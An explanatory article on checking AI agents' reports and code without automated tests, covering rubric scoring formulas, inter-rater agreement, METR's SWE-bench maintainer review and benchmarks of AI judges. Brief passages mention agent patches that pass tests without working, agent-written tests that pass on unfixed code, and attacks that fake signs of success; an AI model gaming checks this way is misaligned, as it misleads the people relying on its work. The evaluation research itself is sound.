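# Checking the Work of AI Agents Where No Automated Test Exists

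## Why a report is harder to check than a program

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening files and running code, and then hands over a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily. Companies now also have them write market studies, financial models and strategy papers, and the recipient has to decide whether the work is good enough to act on. A computer can do part of that checking for a program, but little of it for a report. Agents also generally seem to do better on work that a computer can check. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify. The same agents did significantly worse on challenges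 that required strategic judgement.

### What a software test does

A software test is a small program that runs another program. Suppose a shop needs a function that adds 25% sales tax to a price. The programmer writes down an input, 80, and the expected output, 100. The test runs the function on 80, compares the result with 100 and prints "pass" or "fail". Nobody has to read the function to know whether it passed, and rerunning the test after every change takes almost no effort, so large projects keep thousands of tests.

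All of this depends on somebody having known beforehand that the answer was 100. Ground truth is the correct answer that a checker can compare an output with, if such an answer exists and somebody knows it. Establishing it takes care even in technical fields. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds data-analysis problems for others to solve. Every question needs data files, a fixed answer format and a reference answer that the agent has computed by running code. An AI judge then checks whether the question and the data support only one answer, because a question with two defensible answers has no ground truth to score against.

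A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that decides whether an output is acceptable. The tax test is one, and so is an editor. *Veritas* (2026), a system that automatically writes verifiers for agents' tasks, gives a formal definition in which the verifier receives evidence and returns pass, fail or no verdict. The evidence may include the starting files, the steps the agent took and the final files. "No verdict" is far more common with reports than with code, for example when a reviewer can't find the source of a number but hasn't shown that the number is wrong.

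Suppose a company that makes home batteries asks an agent whether to start selling in a new country. The agent delivers a 30-page market-entry report with 120 factual claims, a spreadsheet model that projects revenue and costs, and a recommendation to enter next year. Six of the claims are wrong. The agent also missed a regulation that requires imported batteries to have a national safety certificate, which takes three years to obtain. Anyone who knew about this regulation would advise against entering.

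The company commissioned the report because it didn't know the answer, so it has no expected output to compare the report with. Errors in the report also won't make it crash, as errors in a program can. A tester can run the tax function on ten thousand prices in a second, but the company will enter this market once, if at all, and then wait years for the result. Benchmark builders face the same difference. In its survey of earlier work, *VADE* (2026) describes software tasks that researchers verify by running the code, and professional deliverables that they grade by expert judgement or by rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria.

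### The parts of a report

A report is a mixture, though, and some of it comes quite close to being testable.

A report's factual claims have right answers that a reviewer can look up. If the agent wrote that the import duty on batteries is 4%, the reviewer can check the tariff schedule. The difficulty is mostly the labour of doing this 120 times, with sources that may be out of date, contradict each other or, as has happened in published reports, not exist.

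Calculations are even easier to check. Given the inputs, a program can recompute every cell of the spreadsheet and flag the ones that don't match. But recomputing doesn't show whether the inputs are right. If one of the six wrong claims is the size of the market, every revenue figure may be wrong even though the formulas are correct.

Inferences are the steps from facts to conclusions, such as reasoning that customers will pay a premium because two competitors have raised their prices. Even if both competitors did raise their prices, the conclusion may not follow (perhaps their costs went up and they lost customers). A true conclusion doesn't show that the inference was sound either. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, point out that an agent may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning or through errors that cancel out. They also warn of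 plausible outputs that create false confidence, such as a sensible-looking medical recommendation with a fabricated rationale. Automatic checks tend to stop working at about the point where inferences have to be judged. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), which deals with scientific and clinical work, notes that a single database query can be validated much as a laboratory instrument can. But once an agent combines information from several databases or clinical systems, no criteria exist for automatically classifying the result as right or wrong, so a human has to review it. Documented intermediate steps can shorten that review.

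Omissions are harder to catch than errors because there is no sentence to check. A reviewer could trace all 120 claims to their sources, correct the six bad ones, recompute the spreadsheet, and still approve a report whose advice would cost the company a great deal of money. To find the missing regulation, the reviewer needs some idea, from outside the report, of what it should contain.

The recommendation depends on values, such as how large a loss the owners can tolerate, and on the future, such as what batteries will cost in three years. Two competent advisers with the same facts could therefore disagree. Even the outcome is an imperfect guide to the quality of the advice, because a profit or loss can be due to luck.

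*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores whole tasks on a scale of this kind. A score of 10 means that a program can check the result with complete certainty. A score of 1 means that only rare experts could judge the work, that they would disagree, and that the task leaves nothing behind to inspect. No single score would fit the whole market-entry report, because its sums belong near the top of the scale and its recommendation much lower.

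### How to measure a checker

Whoever checks the report will also make mistakes. A false pass is when a verifier accepts something it should have rejected, and a false alarm is when it rejects something it should have accepted. Suppose six of the report's 120 claims are wrong. A reviewer flags nine as wrong, but only four of them are. The reviewer has made two false passes and raised five false alarms. The catch rate, the share of real errors that a check detects, is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

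Reporting overall accuracy instead is nearly always a mistake when errors are rare. The reviewer judged 113 of the 120 claims correctly, which is 94%, but a reviewer who approved every claim without opening a source would have scored 95%.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers judge agents' work on 24 banking tasks against 2,464 yes-or-no criteria. The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time and would never find a fault. The researchers therefore score verifiers on how well they identify the unmet criteria.

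These terms apply to a whole deliverable as well as to single claims. Approving a market-entry report that omits the regulation is one false pass, and it matters more than approving the two wrong claims.

Often nobody knows the ground truth, and the best available evidence is whether two graders agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

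κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each mark 110 of 120 claims as correct and 10 as wrong, and their verdicts match on 108 claims, or 90%. If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have said "correct" on (110/120)² of the claims and "wrong" on (10/120)², about 84.7% in total. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), or about 0.35, which is poor. The two bankers who independently judged each criterion for Dücker and colleagues had a raw agreement of 92.1%, only slightly higher, but a kappa of 0.82. Unmet criteria were common in their material, so chance would have produced only about 55% agreement.

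Kappa measures agreement and nothing more. Two reviewers who both overlook the regulation agree perfectly about it.

Measuring false passes and false alarms directly requires cases with known answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) builds such cases for tasks in which agents call tools, change files or write code. It tests each verifier on the reference solution, valid variants that satisfy every requirement in a different way, ordinary errors such as near misses and half-finished work, and attacks that fake signs of success. Each case is labeled from the task's requirements before any verifier runs. Rejecting a valid variant is a false alarm, and accepting an error or an attack is a false pass. Building these cases is tedious but feasible for a function, but it is far from obvious how to list the valid variants of a strategy document.

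### Code is not fully checkable either

Programs are harder to check than this section has suggested so far, because a test checks only what its author thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the best-known measurement of what tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. METR asked maintainers of such projects whether they would have accepted the patches.

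Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems, without being told which patches came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' judgement is evidently noisy, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

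After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, though the benchmark's short tasks make such estimates shaky.

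The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. A small check supports this assumption, as it found valid patches among the failures on only 1 of 27 problems. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, of 138 problems one of its models could not reliably solve, 35.5% had tests so strict that they failed correct code. The rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower, because OpenAI had picked out hard problems, but the 24-point gap may still be somewhat too large. The finding about patches that passed is unaffected, since it doesn't depend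 on the patches that failed.

A later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they could reject correct work. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed.

Agents also write tests themselves, but those tests can pass without showing that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they were no evidence of improvement. The benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the company Cognition, addresses this by running the agent's tests on the original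 code and requiring them to fail.

FrontierCode also contains a fault that ordinary tests of behaviour would miss. The task was to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The screen shows the same text either way, but the maintainer's criteria rule this out because, if somebody later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning will go to the new place. Lu and colleagues therefore combine tests with criteria that an AI judge applies, and a patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero.

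*sudo L7* (2026), which gives agents the kind of responsibility a senior engineer has, uses the same mixture. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria concern something other than whether the code works, and an agent with working code can fail for overstating one claim or not flagging a risk. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

### Semi-verifiable work

Dücker and colleagues use the term "semi-verifiable" for domains where checking requires judgement, in contrast to verifiable domains, where a program can do the checking. The term suits most professional deliverables, because the same file contains parts that can be tested and parts that can't. When they sorted their 2,464 banking criteria by the kind of check needed, about 21% called for recomputing a figure and 16% for comparing a number with its source. Another 31% or so concerned whether the required sections and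 files were there, whether labels were right, and whether a value in one place matched the same value elsewhere. Together these make up roughly two thirds of the criteria, and they leave little room for opinion, though a checker may have to open several files to settle one. Only 5% were mainly about whether required disclosures were present and the qualitative claims fitted the analysis.

The percentages cover only the criteria that experts wrote down, and the experts were trying to write criteria a grader could settle objectively. They therefore don't show that two thirds of the risk in such work can be checked mechanically. With its six wrong claims corrected, the market-entry report could meet a hundred such criteria and earn a high mark, unless one of them concerned safety certificates.

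## How a rubric turns judgement into a score

Suppose the battery company asks an adviser who has launched products in that country to assess its market-entry report. If she only gave it a mark out of ten, the company couldn't tell what the mark was based on or whether another adviser would have given the same one. In rubric grading, she instead lists what a good report on this question must contain and gives each of these criteria a weight. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the results into a score. In large evaluations the grader is usually an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output), which makes mistakes of its own.

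### Writing the criteria

Most of the work in writing a rubric is making each criterion something a grader can decide without having to make other judgements. "The market analysis is thorough" is too vague, because two careful graders could disagree about it. A better criterion is "The report gives the import duty on home batteries as 4%". It contains the answer, so a grader who knows nothing about tariffs can apply it.

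In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave their experts rules for writing rubric criteria. Each criterion should test one thing, contain all the information needed to judge it, and be true or false in a way that most readers would agree on. The list should have no repeats, so that no answer loses marks twice for one mistake. It should also cover every aspect of a perfect answer, though nobody can be sure that a list does.

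*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows successive drafts of one criterion for a question about social media's effect on society. The first draft asks whether the answer talked about "different stuff like politics". The second asks for a few key areas. The final version requires at least five domains of society and lists examples, such as mental health and the economy. Any grader can check for five domains, but, as often happens with precise criteria, the number is a little arbitrary, and an excellent answer about four domains would fail.

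*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists common faults in rubrics. A criterion may bundle several requirements, so the grader has no consistent way to mark an answer that meets only some of them. Another may require the grader to verify a fact without supplying the fact or a source. A whole rubric can be useless if answers of clearly different quality get nearly the same score.

### The arithmetic

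The usual formula is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the adviser writes three criteria. Giving the correct import duty is worth 5 points, listing the main competitors' prices is worth 3, and testing the revenue model against a fall in battery prices is worth 2. The report meets the first two and misses the third, so it scores (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.80.

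She then remembers the safety certificate and adds a fourth criterion, "The report omits the legal bar to entry next year", with a weight of −10. A negative weight marks a fault, so a report that meets this criterion loses 10 points. The agent's report meets it, and the score falls to (8 − 10) / 10 = −0.20.

Akyürek and colleagues use this formula for their headline results, and set a model's average to zero if it is negative. When they compare categories of criteria, they use a second formula that puts the worst possible answer at 0 and the best at 1:

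normalised score = (sum of weights met − sum of negative weights) / (sum of positive weights − sum of negative weights)

The report now gets (8 − 10 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.40. This version has the advantage of depending less on how a criterion is worded. If the adviser had instead offered 10 points for mentioning the legal bar, the report would have scored 8 / 20, which is also 0.40. Under the usual formula, the same omission gives −0.20 or 0.40 depending on how she phrased the criterion. But the normalised formula gives answers credit for faults they avoid. A report that did mention the bar would score 0.90 instead of the 0.80 it gets under the usual formula, and a long list of easily avoided faults would raise everybody's score. Readers therefore need to know both the formula and the rubric to interpret a score.

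Readers would take even 0.40 to mean a mediocre report rather than one with ruinous advice. Adding up weights lets many small merits compensate for one fatal fault. FrontierCode avoided this by giving zero to any patch that missed an essential criterion, and the adviser could do the same with the legal bar.

### What it takes to build one

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, has 101 questions of the kind people give to deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The project took over 2,800 hours of human labour, or roughly an hour for each of its 2,593 criteria. For each question, one person drafted the criteria, a second sent them back until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. These people had a strong background in science or technology and were good at designing tasks. Sharma and colleagues call them experts, but they weren't specialists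 in each question's field. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction makes it mandatory.

Almost 40% of the criteria concern things that the question doesn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The safety certificate would be another example. These criteria accounted for nearly half of the failures in an average task. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. These results are from November 2025 and are weak evidence about today's agents.

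PRBench is larger, with 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria written by 182 lawyers and finance professionals. Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. That is a good rate, but with nearly 18 criteria per question, it leaves about one disputed criterion in each rubric on average. At publication, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. PRBench grades chat answers, though, not the files an agent hands over.

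*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) deals with such files. Its 100 tasks come from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet that shows whether a merger would raise earnings per share. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. The banker who wrote each task first did the work, then compared the result with an AI agent's attempt and wrote the rubric. A second banker reviewed everything until both were satisfied, and two more had to accept it. The rubrics average 150 criteria, each with a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10.

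The rubrics became that long because bankers who graded the same deliverable without a list of criteria pointed out different flaws. Committees of bankers also struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. The rubrics evidently became consistent only after Lau and colleagues supplied criteria drafted by a language model, target weights for each category, and templates in which the banker only had to fill in a key figure.

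The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, scored about 58%. Only 2% of its deliverables met every criterion that the bankers had weighted as critical. In a separate exercise without the rubrics, bankers judged none of the deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fit to send as they were. Lau and colleagues note that even a deliverable that scores above 95 can be unfit for a client. That caution also applies to the stronger models released since.

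### Half marks

A report can partly meet a criterion, for instance by listing the prices of two out of four competitors. Sharma and colleagues therefore let graders mark each criterion as "satisfied" (1), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "not satisfied" (0). They also computed two-level scores by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

Grading with two levels can be more lenient than grading with three. In the paper's social media example, an answer earns 5 points for covering enough domains, misses the 3 points available for discussing regulation, and partly triggers a 4-point penalty for blanket statements without citations. With three levels, half the penalty applies, so the answer gets 5 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8. With two levels, the partly triggered penalty doesn't count, so the answer gets 5.

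Across the whole benchmark, grading on two levels instead of three lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points but didn't change their ranking. It also raised agreement between AI judges and human graders from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain is automatic, since merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them. Still, half marks seem to have added more disagreement than information here. A rubric writer who wants to give partial credit can split a criterion into two yes-or-no criteria.

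### One rubric per task, or one for all

Using one general list of criteria (accurate, complete, relevant, well sourced) for every task takes less work than writing 150 criteria for each, but there is evidence that it detects errors less reliably. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one clinically relevant error in each of a set of AI-written answers to medical questions, then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. Counting ties as half, and with 50% expected by chance, the original scored higher in 61% of pairs when the criteria were specific to the question and in 54% when they were shared across questions.

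Neither figure is good. They differ because a specific criterion gives the grader a fact to check, while one such as "the answer is medically accurate" leaves the grader to work out what is accurate. In a related experiment, the results of a general rubric depended heavily on which model did the grading. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a set of detailed rubrics, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

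General criteria cover more in theory. "The report identifies every legal requirement for entry" includes the safety certificate even if the rubric's author has never heard of it, but the grader then has to know about it. Fill-in templates like the bankers' are a sensible compromise for a company that commissions many reports of the same type.

### Letting a model write the criteria

A language model can draft a rubric in seconds that usually looks reasonable but may be less useful to an AI judge than one written by a person. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had recorded which was better. AI judges picked the better answer less often with the model-written rubrics, by 27 percentage points. The models could check explicit instructions but often missed unstated requirements that a human annotator would see, such as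 rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

*RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that generated rubrics may capture the general aim of a task but lack the fine-grained criteria that experts write. In *C2* (2026), researchers read 80 rubrics written by a small model. About 21% left out an important requirement, and 34% relied entirely on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?". Training the model to write better rubrics cut these shares to 10% and 5%. Models can also make good criteria worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model elaborate on their human-written criteria, agreement between AI judges and people fell by 15 to 20 points. Short examples inside the criteria raised agreement slightly.

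*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by testing draft criteria on actual answers. A language model writes five rubrics for a task, and the system checks how often answers from a strong model and a weak one meet each criterion. The difference between the two rates is the criterion's "edge". If 90% of the strong model's answers and 40% of the weak model's meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then adds criteria from the other drafts and any task requirement that the list doesn't cover. It also has a model write deliberately poor answers that the rubric might overlook, and one answer that should meet every criterion. A separate reviewer, who sees only the task and the answer, points out what is wrong or missing, and these faults become new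 criteria. Finally, the system deletes criteria with a clearly negative edge and those that an evasive answer could meet.

To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models, once by the generated rubric and once by an expert's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks after two rounds of this process. The best competing method reached 0.393, and a plain first draft 0.359. Even at 0.428, the generated rubric and the expert's would often disagree about which answer is better, though two experts' rubrics might also disagree, given what happened with the bankers. If the strong and the weak model both leave out the safety certificate, comparing their answers won't reveal the omission, and the rubric will cover it only if the reviewing model adds it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts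 always review the generated rubrics.

Expert rubrics are an imperfect standard too. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the criteria were vague and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. They also found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench, a set of health conversations, do not score highly on the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. The answers may have been poor, or long rubrics may favour long answers, which busy doctors don't write. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports scored somewhat higher, though a longer report may contain more of what the reader needs.

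### Faults that no criterion lists

Farrow and colleagues' main finding is that a rubric often misses errors its writer didn't anticipate. When they planted an error in an answer, the most common result on all three medical benchmarks they examined was that the score didn't change. In one case, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. On HealthBench, the rubrics scored the original answer higher than the altered one in a majority of pairs for only three of 13 types of error.

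Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least, although the reviewers agreed that they mattered. This is probably because nobody can list every number an answer might get wrong. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped, and caught 91% of fabricated evidence. But this requires knowing the type in advance, and the graders also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The exact rates are uncertain because planted errors may differ from those that models make by themselves, and the original answers may have contained errors too. Similarly, a wrong claim in the market-entry report would lower the score only if a criterion happened to concern it.

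Some faults are contradictions between parts of the work. The report's sales forecast might assume a low price while its cost section assumes expensive battery cells. Each assumption is defensible alone, but the two are incompatible. An author can write criteria for the conflicts she expects. One of the bankers' criteria caught a slide deck that gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion in one place and $201 billion in another. But 120 claims form 7,140 pairs, too many to write a criterion for each. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), which is about judging creative writing, argues more generally that a weighted average of separate marks can't capture how well the parts of a work fit together.

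The same work points out that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, so it can miss value the evaluator never thought of. Suppose the agent had proposed licensing the battery design to a local manufacturer that already holds the certificate. This could be the best idea in the report, but it would score no points. The report might even lose marks for having no launch budget.

The person writing a rubric also normally takes the question as given. If the company's real problem is that its customers are leaving, a report on entering a new country could meet every criterion and still be a waste of money. The adviser could add a criterion for challenging the premise, but she would do so only if she already doubted it.

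### What the list is good for

These gaps are serious, but the adviser's mark out of ten has most of them too, and they are harder to see there. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score gives no reasons and leaves room for biases unrelated to quality. With a rubric, people who disagree about a score can find the line they disagree about. If the finance director thinks that testing the model against falling prices should be worth 5 points instead of 2, everyone can see that the change would lower the score from 0.80 to 8 / 13, or about 0.62, and debate whether to make it.

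Experts also seem to agree more about individual criteria than about whole deliverables. Lau and colleagues found that two bankers who marked the same criteria gave the same verdict 84.6% of the time. When one banker gave a whole deliverable one of the better ratings for how close it was to being ready to send, the other agreed well under 50% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the readiness scale had five levels and the criteria only two, but the gap is large. A list of criteria also reminds graders what to look for. Many bankers who had compared deliverables without one later admitted they hadn't checked whether key spreadsheet values were formulas or typed-in numbers, a critical distinction in banking.

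The scores do help predict whether work is usable. Deliverables that scored at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely as the rest to be rated "needs light edits" or better. For comparison, a deliverable that one banker had rated this highly was 3.68 times as likely to get such a rating from a second banker. Lau and colleagues chose the 80% cut-off because it worked best on these same ratings, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

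A rubric can also improve with use. Once somebody at the battery company learns about the safety certificate, the company can add one line to the rubric to check for it in every later report, and can regrade the old ones.

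## How accurately AI judges apply a rubric

Marking a long rubric by hand is slow, so large evaluations use AI judges. For their benchmark of AI judges, Peng, Qi and colleagues had two groups of people mark 2,458 criteria and then settled the disagreements (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026). The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion. The best AI judges come fairly close to human graders when a criterion spells out what to look for, but they do much worse when they have to notice a fault by themselves.

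### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest judge is a single call to a language model. For research reports, Peng and colleagues give it the user's question, the whole report and one criterion. The judge answers "yes" or "no" with a brief justification. They instruct it to accept paraphrases and to answer "no" if the report covers the criterion only partially. A program repeats this for every criterion and enters the verdicts into the score formula.

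This kind of judge checks whether the report contains what the rubric asks for, without looking up whether it is true. If the adviser's rubric gives the import duty on batteries as 4%, a report with the same figure will pass, even if the government raised the duty last month.

Deliverables that consist of several files are harder to judge, because the designer has to decide what the judge sees. Dücker and colleagues compared four designs on BankerVerifierBench, their set of 2,464 criteria that bankers had marked on 24 tasks. AutoRubric reads only the trace, the record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results, and never opens the finished files. Archipelago finds the files that the agent changed, extracts their text and judges each criterion from that. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files, but follows a workflow that its designers fixed beforehand.

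The fourth design, Gandalf, is the researchers' own. It is an agent with a terminal and a file editor, and for each criterion it chooses which files to open and what to calculate. It works on a copy of the work it is grading, so it can't alter the original. It returns each verdict with its reasoning and the evidence it checked, and it doesn't see the criteria's weights.

### Four designs on the bankers' work

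The main measure in this comparison is the F1 score on unmet criteria. It combines the catch rate, which here is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as unmet, with precision, the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that marks everything as met scores 0, and one that marks everything as unmet scores 0.50 on this material. All four judges in the table used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The cost is for grading all 24 deliverables once.

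| Judge | What it reads | Wrong verdicts | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The trace | 11.1% | 0.80–0.86 (range implied by its error rate) | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, by a fixed workflow | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | The files, as it chooses | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 |

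Gandalf caught about 86% of the unmet criteria. Its small lead over Archipelago could be due to chance, but it cost about a fifth as much. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the gap was much larger (0.892 against 0.765), mainly because Archipelago rejected far more work that the bankers had accepted. Agent-as-a-Judge missed more than a third of the unmet criteria, even though it opens the files.

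AutoRubric did this well without seeing any deliverables. Many criteria concern actions that the trace records, such as writing a value or creating a section. But AutoRubric sends the full trace again for every criterion, so its grading cost over five times as much as running the agents.

Dücker and colleagues were testing their own product, Gandalf, which is a reason for some caution. They also tested RewardKit, a similar judge that another team developed at the same time. RewardKit matched Gandalf with three of four language models, scored 0.012 lower with the fourth, and was 24–44% cheaper with all four. Gandalf's performance is therefore probably due to the general approach of letting the judge inspect the files freely.

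Gandalf's 9.2% error rate may be up to about twice that of a single banker. The two bankers who marked every criterion disagreed on 7.9% of them. Since there were only two possible verdicts, one banker must have been wrong each time, so the average banker was wrong on at least 4%. The deliverables came from two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, and newer agents may make subtler errors that are harder for both AI judges and bankers to catch.

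The error rates vary a lot with the type of check:

| Type of check | AutoRubric | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a number with its source | 5.9% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| Required sections and files | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Recomputing a figure | 11.8% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| Order of dates and periods | 11.1% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Labels and titles | 9.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
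| Disclosures and qualitative claims | 9.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Accounting conventions | 16.2% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Matching a value across sheets or files | 14.1% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 15.4% |
| Visual presentation | 17.0% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |

Gandalf is weakest on visual presentation, but a badly aligned slide rarely does serious harm. Mistakes about whether values match across files are more worrying, and every judge was wrong on at least 14% of criteria of this kind. A judge might, for example, miss that a sales forecast and a cost section rely on different battery prices.

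Dücker and colleagues also expected Gandalf to benefit from written guidance on banking conventions and from access to the market-data tools that the agents had used. Neither measurably changed F1, which was 0.877 with both additions and with neither. The guidance did make Gandalf a little stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also raised more false alarms. Expert knowledge may still be useful to judges. In this test, many of the criteria already stated the expected value, and the agents had already saved the market data they retrieved in the folder that Gandalf inspects. A rubric that stated only "the valuation follows standard practice" would be a fairer test of the guidance.

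The evidence a judge needs also depends on the task. On a second set of 396 criteria, about personal-assistant work such as booking appointments and sending messages, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%. Extracted file text is poor evidence of whether a message was sent, whereas the trace records it. AutoRubric's F1 on this set was 0.934, close to Gandalf's 0.955, and it cost $1.43 compared with $7.68 for Gandalf.

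Finding the right evidence matters even more when there is a lot of it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate websites. These agents' work may leave hundreds of screenshots. The judge rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the judge goes by the screenshot. Its reported false-pass rates are 1–8%, compared with at least 22% for one earlier judge and at least 45% for another. The earlier judges use older models, which may explain part of the gap.

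### Right totals, wrong verdicts

A judge can get the overall score almost exactly right while getting some individual verdicts wrong. Suppose a report meets 66 of 100 criteria, and the judge is right on 95% of the met criteria and 90% of the unmet ones. On average, it wrongly fails 3.3 of the met criteria and wrongly passes 3.4 of the unmet ones. These errors nearly cancel, so it reports about 66 criteria as met even though about seven verdicts are wrong. One of those errors could be serious, such as wrongly passing the criterion for the safety certificate, and the total would not reveal it.

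Gandalf's errors also nearly cancelled out in the total. In an average run with Gemini 3 Flash, it got 226 of its 2,464 verdicts wrong, but it marked 1,636 criteria as met when the true number was 1,633.

The two kinds of error cancel out only when the work is of about this quality. For the judge in the example:

reported share met = 0.95 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share) = 0.10 + 0.85 × true share

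An excellent report that meets 90 criteria would score 86.5, and a poor one that meets 30 would score 35.5. The judge thus underrates good work and overrates poor work, shrinking a real difference of 60 points to 51. Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula to correct the total, but can't tell from this which verdicts were wrong.

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make importantly different errors, because F1 gives false passes and false alarms equal weight. When Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf on GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 hardly changed, going from 0.864 to 0.849. But it wrongly passed about 22 of the 831 unmet criteria, down from 115, and wrongly failed about 266 of the 1,633 met ones, up from 111. The reported share of criteria met fell from 66% to 56% for the same deliverables.

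Which model is better depends on how it is used. A company that would lose a lot of money by acting on a bad report should prefer the strict judge and pay someone to review its false alarms. A company that only wants to know if this month's agent is better than last month's can use either, as long as it doesn't switch between them.

### Research reports and coding traces

Peng and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges on their benchmark, RuVerBench, which has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for the traces of coding agents. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and the traces about 49,000. They score each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that passes everything gets 50. They calculate this for four categories of criteria in each domain and average the results.

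The best score on research reports was 94.7, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On coding traces it was 89.4, by GPT-5.4.

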